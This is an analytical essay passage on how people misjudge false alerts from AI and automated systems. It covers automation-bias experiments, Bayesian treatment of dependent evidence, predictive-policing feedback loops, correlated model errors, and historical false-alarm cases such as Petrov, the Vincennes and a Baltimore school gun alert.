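The four inattentive students are also harder to classify than they appear in the table. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. Their mistake matched the aid's diagnosis, because the flow would have been standard if the diagnosis had been right.

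Manzey and colleagues attribute this to inattention. It could also be an effect of the hypothesis on perception or memory, like the trouble people had seeing the red spades in Heuer's playing card example. A student who merely hadn't paid attention might have said "I don't know" or guessed a value at random. But the students answered the questionnaire after they had accepted the diagnosis, so someone who couldn't remember the flow might have worked out what it should have been. Airline pilots may do something similar. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions after a simulated flight were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Researchers could separate the two explanations by tracking people's eyes and asking about each reading as soon as it disappeared.

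Incomplete checking is similarly hard to interpret. Suppose the aid reports a leaking valve when the valve is blocked. Low pressure would fit both faults, but low flow would fit only the blockage. A student who checks only the pressure before sending the repair order has seen no evidence that could have revealed the mistake. Students were searching one-sidedly if they tended to choose such readings or stopped as soon as one fitted the diagnosis, but not if they simply had too much else to do.

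Manzey and colleagues report how many of the six left their checks incomplete, but not whether those people skipped the readings most likely to contradict the aid. Some of the six may therefore have searched one-sidedly, like the person at the bank.

### When the expert and the machine make the same mistake

The Berlin students saw the machine's diagnosis before they had one of their own. Rosenbacke uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where a person already holds a wrong opinion and a machine then makes the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes Rosenbacke's study of doctors who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

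That proportion doesn't prove bias, because doctors have a reason to look again only when the AI contradicts them. To show confirmation bias, researchers need evidence that people give advice more weight because it agrees with them.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for this in 28 experts, almost all of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with help from a real AI model, which showed its own estimate and marked the cells it had detected. The model was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. The researchers then focused on answers that were off by more than five percentage points.

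When the expert's earlier estimate, the AI's figure and the final answer were all too high or all too low, the final answer tended to be closer to the AI's figure if the earlier estimate was too. For each additional percentage point between the earlier estimate and the AI's figure, the final answer tended to be about 0.61 points further from the AI's figure.

The researchers recognise that this result alone doesn't show bias. An expert could always give 61% of the weight to her own estimate and 39% to the AI's. If her estimate is 40% and the AI's is 50%, she will settle on 43.9%, 6.1 points from the AI's figure. If the AI's estimate is 60%, she will settle on 47.8%, 12.2 points away. Her final estimate is 0.61 points further from the AI's for each extra point of initial disagreement, even though she gives all advice the same weight.

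Rosbach and colleagues therefore estimated the weights separately for advice that was close to the expert's earlier estimate and advice that was not.

| | AI within 15 points of the earlier estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

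The experts gave more weight to the AI when it roughly agreed with them and were more confident in wrong answers, as we would expect from confirmation bias.

The comparison has problems, though. Only the left-hand column was limited to cases where the AI was wrong by more than five points and the expert's two answers and the AI's figure all erred in the same direction. The two sets of answers therefore differ in more than how close the advice was, and selecting cases partly by the final answer can distort the weights. It is also hard to tell which of two numbers someone followed when the numbers are close together.

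Even if the difference in weights is real, some of it may be reasonable. An expert who looks at an image and estimates that about 30% of the cells are tumour cells has some reason to doubt an AI estimate of 80%. If the AI estimate is 35% and both estimates are wrong for the same reason, the expert can't know that.

False confirmation from a threat alert matters most when somebody already has a suspect. A manager who has disliked a clerk for years may take a false alert about the clerk as proof. The same thing, such as the clerk's habit of working late, could even have caused both the manager's suspicion and the alert.

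### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also put the pathologists under time pressure for half of the images in each round. A bar counted down ten seconds, and the image blurred before the time was up, though the pathologists could still answer late. The researchers expected this to increase confirmation bias, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe.

The experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant increase. The link between agreement and acceptance weakened, from 0.65 extra points per point of disagreement to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure seems to reduce confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias takes over.

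The expert with fixed weights suggests a simpler explanation, because her figure of 0.61 was the weight she gave to her own estimate. If time pressure makes experts give less weight to their own estimates and more to the AI's, the figure will fall even if they were never biased towards advice that agreed with them. The fall from 0.65 to 0.56 may therefore be another measure of the increase in reliance. To find out whether confirmation bias changed, the researchers needed to compare the weights for close and distant advice with and without time pressure, but they repeated only the first analysis.

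Other research on time pressure has had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time, and another that found more confirmation bias in legal judgments made under time pressure. In a study of software testers, time pressure made no significant difference.

Like the West Point cadets, the pathologists had formed their own opinions before they saw the machine's output, so falling back on those opinions meant resisting the machine. A hurried analyst whose first opinion came from the alert would be falling back on the alert itself, so the pathologists' case doesn't show that hurry protects against confirmation bias.

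A ten-second countdown is also closer to the time pressure on a missile warning officer than to the pressure on a pathologist. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting. A security analyst with a queue of alerts is in much the same position and can decide which ones to hurry.

### Reviewing suggestions labelled as AI

The largest of these experiments used a clerical task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that the screen attributed to an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the mistakes.

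Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others did, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones, and they were no less accurate overall. A bank would create a similar incentive if it required a written explanation only from analysts who close an alert.

About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance and warn that people who like automation rely on it too much.

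But the task favoured the sceptics. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, and four of the seven figures were wrong. A worker who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same habit might have made them less accurate than the enthusiasts.

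Online workers who saw three wrong figures at the start treated later figures much like workers who saw three correct ones. A single early failure seemed to make the Berlin students more careful. The warning light stayed red when a repair failed, so the students could see the failure, whereas the online workers had to spot the mistakes themselves. This may explain the difference.

Many of the workers' errors had little to do with bias. They caught 82% of mistakes such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the accounting rules. Someone who doesn't understand the rules may accept a wrong figure even after an honest and complete check. Everyone in the experiment saw the supposed AI suggestions, so there is no comparison group to show how many errors workers would have made without them.

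### How often anyone observed one-sided search

| Study | Aid | How often people accepted wrong advice | Record of what they opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | Program that announced instrument events | 65% of wrong instructions, according to the NASA report | None |
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012, first experiment | Alarm with a diagnosis | 43% of people | Complete |
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012, second experiment | Alarm with a diagnosis | 12.5% of people | Complete, with questions about what they saw |
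| Rosbach and colleagues, 2024 | Real AI model that counted tumour cells | No yes-or-no choice | None |
| Beck and colleagues, 2025 | Prepared figures labelled as AI | 18% to 69%, depending on the type of mistake | None, apart from time per screen |

None of these experiments directly observed people choosing evidence because it would support the machine. Some, including the West Point study, did not record what people opened, so a reader who blames one-sided search is inferring it from a wrong answer.

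In the Berlin logs, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis across the two experiments. Sixteen of them had opened everything they needed, so one-sided search cannot explain their mistakes. It could explain at most the other 13 (45%), and probably fewer, because some of those students must have been too busy or too trusting to finish checking.

Researchers have found one-sided searching in other settings. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Mendel and colleagues in which 13% of psychiatrists sought information supporting their initial diagnosis and neglected information against it. These psychiatrists were more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. If a machine's label biases the search in the same way, a similar experiment that replaces the initial diagnosis with an alert should be able to show it.

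The Berlin result probably can't be carried over to long investigations without such an experiment. The aid was simple, and each fault had a known set of readings that would confirm it or rule it out. The master alarm was also right every time, so the students never had to decide whether there was a problem. They only accepted a wrong explanation of a real one. An analyst investigating the clerk has no agreed list of records to open and can search one-sidedly for hours without skipping a required check. It is also easier to explain away a clean record than to disregard an instrument.

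## When evidence found after an alert counts as corroboration

An analyst can read every record on the clerk fairly and still become too sure that a false alert is real if the records depend on the alert or on one another and the analyst counts them as separate evidence. Investigators can make a warning seem confirmed in four ways: by using one source repeatedly, reporting only the records that fit, creating new records when they respond, or provoking the people they are watching.

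### How much a finding should change the odds

Bayes' theorem is easier to apply to a series of findings in its odds form. In the earlier screening example, the odds that an alert was real were 90 to 999, or about 0.09, which is the same as a probability of 8.3%. For each new finding,

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the threat is real divided by its probability if it isn't. If 60% of thieves and 20% of innocent staff log in from home, a login from home has a likelihood ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the threat is real unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

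Suppose the analyst finds three items with a ratio of 3 each. If the items are independent, the odds become 0.09 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2.43, which is a probability of 71%. The items are independent if finding one makes the others no more likely, both among thieves the software has flagged and among innocent staff it has flagged.

Now suppose the three items are a colleague's remark that the clerk is unhappy at work, the same remark from the clerk's manager, and a note in the personnel file. If the manager heard it from the colleague and then wrote the note, all three count as one piece of evidence. The odds of theft are 0.09 × 3 = 0.27, a probability of 21%. An analyst who counted the three items as independent would wrongly think theft more likely than not.

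Evidence found after an alert can simply repeat the alert. If the software flags an account for late-night copying and the analyst finds that copying in the server log, the log rules out a software error but adds no evidence of theft. Every account correctly flagged for late-night copying has a log like that, whether or not its owner is a thief.

Evidence that only repeats an alert is harder to recognize when the case file omits the alert. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes American traffic stops in which the role of an AI flag became known only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. An investigator who later reads about such a stop, but not the flag behind it, may mistake the stop for independent grounds for suspicion.

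### Counting the records that don't fit

Suppose the analyst opens ten records. Each has a 90% chance of fitting theft if the clerk is a thief and a 30% chance if the clerk is innocent, independently of the others. A record that fits therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, as before. The analyst picks out three that fit and sends them to the head of security, who assumes that the analyst opened only three and puts the chance of theft at 71%.

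But at least three of the ten records would fit 62% of the time if the clerk were innocent, and almost always if the clerk were a thief. The head of security has learned only that at least three fitted. That has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.62), so it raises the probability that the clerk is a thief from 8.3% to about 13%.

The analyst has seen all ten records and can do better by also counting those that don't fit. Each of these has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one-seventh, so one record that doesn't fit nearly cancels two that do.

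| Records that fit, out of ten | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 36% |
| 8 | 92% |

Six fits out of ten make theft less likely than it was before the analyst opened anything, even though they may look damning. A result of exactly three fits nearly clears the clerk, yet the analyst could still send the head of security a file that looks like a strong case. A case form with a space for suspicious findings and none for clean records would be enough to cause this, without any dishonesty.

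### Patrols that add to the crime figures

Suppose the bank responds to the alert by recording everything the clerk does. A month later it has forty unusual events on file for that clerk and none for the other clerks, whose activity it did not record.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to forecast where crime is likely, and police then patrol those places. Officers patrolling a flagged street will record offences that would otherwise go unrecorded.

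In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined drug crime in Oakland, California. Neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. It flagged the places that were already over-represented in those records. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

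Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by assuming that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those crimes to the records used for later forecasts. The forecast crime rate in the flagged places exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. They describe this as "selection bias meets confirmation bias". Because they chose the 20% themselves, the simulation shows which way the forecasts would move but not how far they would move in a real city.

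Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model with one officer, two areas and an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day somebody draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls therefore represents both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that the officer will go to A the next day.

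Even if the two areas have equal crime, the patrols may not settle at an even split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

Now suppose the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Splitting patrols in proportion to these rates would send 48% to A and 52% to B, but the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. B gains balls slightly faster, which brings more visits, which bring more balls. Once A's share of the balls has fallen to 10%, A receives only about 9% of the new ones, so its share keeps falling.

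"Eventually" can mean a very long time, though. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, and we ignore luck, B would need about three trillion balls before A's share fell to 10%. A bigger difference between the areas speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, letting old records gradually disappear. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier area, which should have received 57% of them.

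Police records also include crimes that residents report, regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports can't entirely remove the problem, but in their urn model the reports reduce it a lot. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. In a simulation of PredPol's own algorithm, the feedback seemed to persist even with many reports.

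The proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and officers discover crime on a tenth of visits to each area, the records will contain nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 for each, matching the equal rates of discovery. Crimes reported to police stay in the records. A department could also keep every crime and give it less weight where patrols are frequent, much as the bank could count the clerk's odd events per hour of monitoring.

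In the simulations, the corrected forecasts settled around the true rates. But the correction assumes that a visit to either area uncovers crime at that area's true rate, so it could fail if officers in a flagged area stopped people for things they would ignore elsewhere.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chapman and colleagues that isolates the effect of feedback. Chapman's team scattered simulated crimes at random, so no area was a true hotspot. Hotspots had still formed after 48 days of simulated patrols with PredPol's algorithm, but none formed when the team removed the feedback. Chapman and colleagues blame the theory of crime behind the algorithm. Semsar and colleagues point out that only ten areas received police, so the limited number of patrols might explain the result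 instead.

### Replies and field evidence

Readers of the Oakland article objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests and doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the human-rights data analysis group HRDAG, Lum replied that the Oakland data included incidents that had not led to an arrest, and that drug crime was a useful test because health surveys measure drug use separately. Lum added that crime reports can also mislead, because some communities report more of their crimes than others.

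*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested for bias in a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day between 2011 and 2013, officers received target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source chosen at random. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

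This is reassuring about forecasts that use victims' reports, but it doesn't rule out feedback. Officers had target areas on both kinds of day, so the trial can't show what ordinary patrols would have done. Semsar and colleagues note that the researchers didn't examine where police would concentrate after long use. Dividing arrests by crimes could also hide feedback if patrols increased both numbers. Brantingham and colleagues are less optimistic about forecasts that use arrests or offences over which officers have discretion.

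In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured how patrols affect the records. In November 2019, a large American police force added two types of burglary to the crimes its PredPol software used. The software kept calculating the old target areas but stopped showing them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare areas of similar risk that officers had and had not been told to patrol. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target areas. The evidence that they increased reported traffic incidents was weaker.

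Jabri points out that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. Patrols that deter burglars reduce recorded burglaries, so the area becomes less likely to appear in the next forecast. The original warning may look false because police acted on it. Patrols that stop drivers increase recorded traffic offences. In the simulations by Lum and Isaac and by Ensign and colleagues, patrols do not prevent crime, so the results probably apply better to drug possession than to burglary.

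Semsar and colleagues also left out deterrence when they simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood. Patrols became more concentrated both with PredPol's algorithm and with simpler maps of past crime like those police used before. In some scenarios the extra police went to White neighbourhoods. Feedback therefore doesn't require sophisticated software, and it won't necessarily harm the same group in every city.

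It can't start if officers ignore the forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and matched fewer than 100 to a reported crime of the right type. Plainfield officials said they never used the software to direct patrols. Reporters asked 37 other departments for an arrest that came directly from a forecast, and none could name one.

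Outsiders can rarely check whether officers followed the forecasts. When reporters were preparing The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), only one of 38 agencies gave them more than a few days of data on when officers were in the flagged areas. Without that data, nobody can apply the correction for patrols or tell whether a department needs it.

### Precautions that provoke the other side

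Unlike patrols, which mostly change what the police see, a military alert can change how the other side acts. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to.

One side's precautions can seem to confirm the other's warning, as with Able Archer. Suppose a country's commanders react to a false warning by putting their bombers in the air, and the rival responds by fuelling its missiles. If the first country's satellites photograph the fuelling, the photographs can seem to confirm the warning, even though the rival was reacting to the bombers.

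The commanders should give the photographs less weight if the sight of the bombers could have prompted the fuelling. Suppose a country planning an attack would fuel its missiles 90% of the time, and one that wasn't would do so in only 3% of ordinary weeks. Fuelling would then have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise an 8.3% chance of a planned attack to 73%. But if a peaceful rival would fuel its missiles 60% of the time after seeing the bombers, the ratio is only 1.5 and the chance rises to 12%.

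The commanders therefore need to know what the rival could have seen, and when. Fuelling that began before the bombers took off would still count fully as evidence. The photo interpreters may not know when the bombers took off, just as the analysts who studied Iraqi trucks did not realise how much more often the satellites were taking pictures.

Unlike the other three routes, provocation can create the danger that the warning described. The rival wasn't planning an attack when the alert sounded, but its leaders may now decide to strike first because they think the bombers are coming. The fuelling should barely change the commanders' view of whether the original warning was true, but they may be right to worry much more about the next hour. Calling the bombers back reduces that danger but leaves the commanders' country more exposed if the warning was true.

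### When several AI models agree

Suppose the bank buys a second AI model, which also flags the clerk. Like the first, it flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent staff. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises the probability of theft from 8.3% to 89%. If the second model is the first one sold under another name, the probability stays at 8.3%.

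Most pairs of models will fall somewhere in between. Suppose both learned from the same old cases and tend to mistake backups for theft. The second model flags 95% of the thieves the first caught, but also 60% of the innocent staff the first flagged. If it also flags the clerk, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the probability of theft rises only to about 12%. Disagreement would be more informative, because if the second model did not flag the clerk, the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or one-eighth, and the probability would fall to about 1%.

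The second model could have these faults and still flag only 1% of innocent staff overall, so its ordinary test results wouldn't show them. The bank would have to run it on the first model's known false alarms and count how many it also flagged.

Crime forecasting models can agree because they share data. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which victims in some districts reported a smaller share of the crimes against them. A simple moving average and a more elaborate model both predicted fewer hotspots in those districts, whatever the actual crime rate. Consulting both models would have given an official little more reason to think a district safe than consulting one. Similarly, Lum says in the replies for HRDAG that any reasonable machine-learning model would have made much the same predictions from the Oakland data.

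*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) proposes that American and British intelligence agencies use a set of models trained on different types of data and have analysts compare the outputs. The paper recommends this mainly to avoid the cost and security problems of combining all the data in one system, but using different data should also reduce the number of mistakes the models share.

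Using models from different suppliers may not reduce shared errors by much. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that geopolitical crises are rare and that data on them is scarce and inconsistent, so the models may have to learn from many of the same few wars. The proposal also begins with shared data standards. These would make the models easier to compare, but a mistake in how the standards classify a conflict could affect every model.

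### Analysts who read what a ranking system shows them

Human analysts can also share a source without realising it. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) considers systems that choose which intelligence reports to show each analyst, without the analyst having to search. These systems usually learn what is relevant from behaviour like clicks.

Suppose an alert warns of possible missile shipments at a foreign port. The agency has 1,000 reports on the port, of which 50 mention missiles. Analysts click on those, and the system learns to rank similar reports higher. Soon an analyst has read 40 reports, and 75% of them mention missiles, compared with 5% of all the agency's reports on the port.

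The contents of a particular report may still be good evidence, but the number of missile reports on the screen is not. To judge that number, the analyst would have to consider how many reports the system would have shown if the port were harmless. After so many clicks, it might well have shown 30. Treating the number as evidence is the same mistake as listing only the records that fit, except that the software made the selection and the analyst may not know that it did.

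One analyst's clicks may also affect what colleagues see. The article cites experiments with music recommendations in which initially random rankings grew more pronounced because people clicked on whatever was near the top. If ten analysts read the same highly ranked reports and all conclude that the port handles missiles, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be.

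The article argues that the effect could spread from what analysts read to what agencies collect. It quotes Paul Pillar, who compared intelligence before the Iraq war to a field of rocks with too few people to turn them all over. Policymakers kept asking about certain rocks, and the resulting reports made what lay under those rocks seem a bigger part of the problem than it was. A ranking system could direct attention in the same way without any political pressure. Like the officer in Ensign's urn model, the agency would then need to allow for how hard it had looked in each place.

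There is still little evidence for this in intelligence work. Many simulations show users reading an increasingly narrow range of material, but they typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The article acknowledges that it is difficult to tell how much real ranking systems change people's preferences. In studies where people were paid to stay off social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others.

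## What recorded false alarms show

Researchers who run experiments and simulations know which warnings are false because they wrote them. With real alarms, somebody has to work that out afterwards. It helps to ask the same four questions about each case: what the machine reported, what information contradicted it, who looked at that information, and what happened next.

### Why the known cases are unusual

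False alarms usually become public because they nearly caused a disaster or hurt somebody. Analysts dismiss many others that nobody writes about. Some also stay hidden because nobody discovers they were false. If a bank's investigators treat an innocent clerk's odd habits as proof of theft and the clerk resigns, the bank will count the alert as a success. Self-validating warnings like this one are therefore probably rarer among known false alarms than among all false alarms, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often people are misled by them.

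People's reasons are also harder to establish than their actions. An officer who rejected a false alarm may later remember better grounds for doubt than he had at the time. Hindsight affects investigators too, as it did the historians who studied groupthink. Recorded times and radar tracks are better evidence than later explanations.

### Two missile warnings that officers rejected

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites, which had detected no launches, and concluded within minutes that the attack wasn't real. By then some fighter aircraft had taken off.

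This check worked because the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so it had not affected the sites' own data. Asking another command post what its screen showed would have been much less useful, since several were displaying the same imaginary attack.

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), Petrov doubted the alert because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He decided that it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight through clouds for missiles. Petrov had to decide before ground radar could contradict the alert, since real missiles would have come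 over the horizon only some minutes later.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a real attack had a 1% chance of appearing as five missiles and a system fault had a 20% chance. The ratio is then 0.05, and an officer who started at even odds would put the chance of an attack at about 5%. But an attack of several hundred missiles would also appear as five if only the first five had been detected. If a real attack might well begin that way, the number was much weaker evidence of a false alarm.

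Petrov's argument would have misled the officers at NORAD, because their false alarm showed the kind of massive attack he would have found more believable. Their check was better because it did not depend on guessing how the enemy would behave.

Petrov also had reasons to believe the alert. Seven months earlier, the KGB had told its London station to watch for preparations for a NATO attack, so he could easily have seen the five missiles as confirming what Soviet intelligence already feared. He didn't, which is evidence that an alarming label and a fearful organisation don't always determine an officer's judgment. But he is only one officer, and he is famous because he was right. He told interviewers years later that he had not been certain.

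According to Messmer, his superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol. An officer who heard about this might conclude that it was safer to pass on the next alert, even if he thought it was false.

### What the Vincennes crew saw

Petrov's expectations helped him reject a false alert, but on 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes crew's expectations seem to have led them to misjudge correct data. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

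Accounts differ on what the ship's Aegis combat system showed the crew. If it identified an airliner and the crew overruled it, then people rejected a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information" and reported a descending military aircraft. By this account, the crew seem to have missed the correct identification rather than understood and rejected it.

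Kahn and colleagues explain that Aegis or its operators labeled each radar track with an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile, so the system probably did not display the words "civilian airliner". Operators who labeled a track by hand had to judge its location, speed and electronic emissions, and its response to the Identification Friend or Foe system, which queries an aircraft's transponder.

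The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data recorded by the ship, which showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. During the encounter, however, a crew member reported a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Others then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The investigators suggested that some of the crew had unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

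The consoles gave altitude as a number, so somebody had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The system's measurements were correct, but people misidentified the aircraft. On this evidence, the case is closer to confirmation bias than to algorithm aversion. The hypothesis came from the crew and their situation, not from a false machine alert.

That hypothesis had some basis. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, that intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. But a correct altitude reading should have mattered even to a crew that strongly expected an attack. Suppose the crew thought an attack was 80% likely. If an airliner leaving an airport would be climbing 95% of the time and an attacking fighter only 20% of the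 time, noticing the climb would have reduced the chance of an attack to about 46%.

Navy training could push sailors in the other direction. A 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct answer from its transponder. The manual postdates the shootdown, so it can't explain what the crew did, but it shows how a rule can lead sailors to label a contact hostile because information is missing. A ship might get no answer because the aircraft's transponder is broken or, as the manual warned, because the ship's own equipment is faulty.

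The US Army had nearly the opposite problem in 2003 with Patriot, a missile defence system that works much like Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the Army's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator confirmed an attack on a track that the system had wrongly identified.

Kahn and colleagues blame how the Army taught operators to use Patriot. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time for a decision. Critics said the training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had given operators another reason to trust it. This account fits operators skipping the check better than it fits them discounting contrary evidence, but knowing that an operator pressed a button isn't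 enough to infer what the operator looked at.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Police alerts leave more time for checking than missile warnings do, and sometimes leave better records. On 20 October 2025, security software called Omnilert flagged a possible gun in camera footage from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student in the footage, Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, describes what happened that evening.

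| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The police who responded found no gun. Allen told a local television station that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him before handcuffing him (WMAR, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

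In an article republished by Salon, Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia write that police cars arrived "within moments" of the false identification, and they use the case as an example of people treating a machine's probabilities as certainties. The timetable doesn't fit that description very well, because the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert and reviewers had rejected it within about two minutes. One reviewer worked with the county police, so someone connected to the department knew the alert was false before its officers set out.

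Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had made no difference. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal received the alert by text message, opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could easily overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and learning from the police that the school grounds were clear.

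The principal therefore checked the alert, but mostly by looking again at the footage that had triggered it. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object near the hip. Anyone who enlarged the image would see the same hand and object, so the image could seem to confirm the alert without adding any information. The safety staff's decision would have added information, because they had experience judging such images.

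The call also does not show that the principal was sure there was a gun. The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required staff to notify the police. As with the bank's alerts, a call can be worth making even when a real threat is unlikely, although here most of the harm from a needless call fell on Allen.

The alert reached the patrol officers as a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon," according to the school system's statement. An officer who hears such a report may think a witness saw a gun, but this one began with software that flagged an image and passed through people who were nowhere near the student.

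Allen's family suspected that race had played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which does not use a person's race. But Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

### Angela Lipps and a face-recognition match

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent five months in jail because face-recognition software wrongly linked her to frauds in North Dakota. According to Lungu and Johnson, she had never been to North Dakota. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four of her grandchildren, and she left jail on 24 December 2025.

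Lipps's whereabouts at the time of the frauds contradicted the match. Lungu and Johnson don't describe what the police checked before the arrest. Investigators may have checked nothing, looked only for evidence that fitted the match, or known that she lived far away and decided that she must have travelled. Her five-month imprisonment is some evidence that the error was more than a single hasty decision, since there were presumably many chances in that time to ask where she had been.

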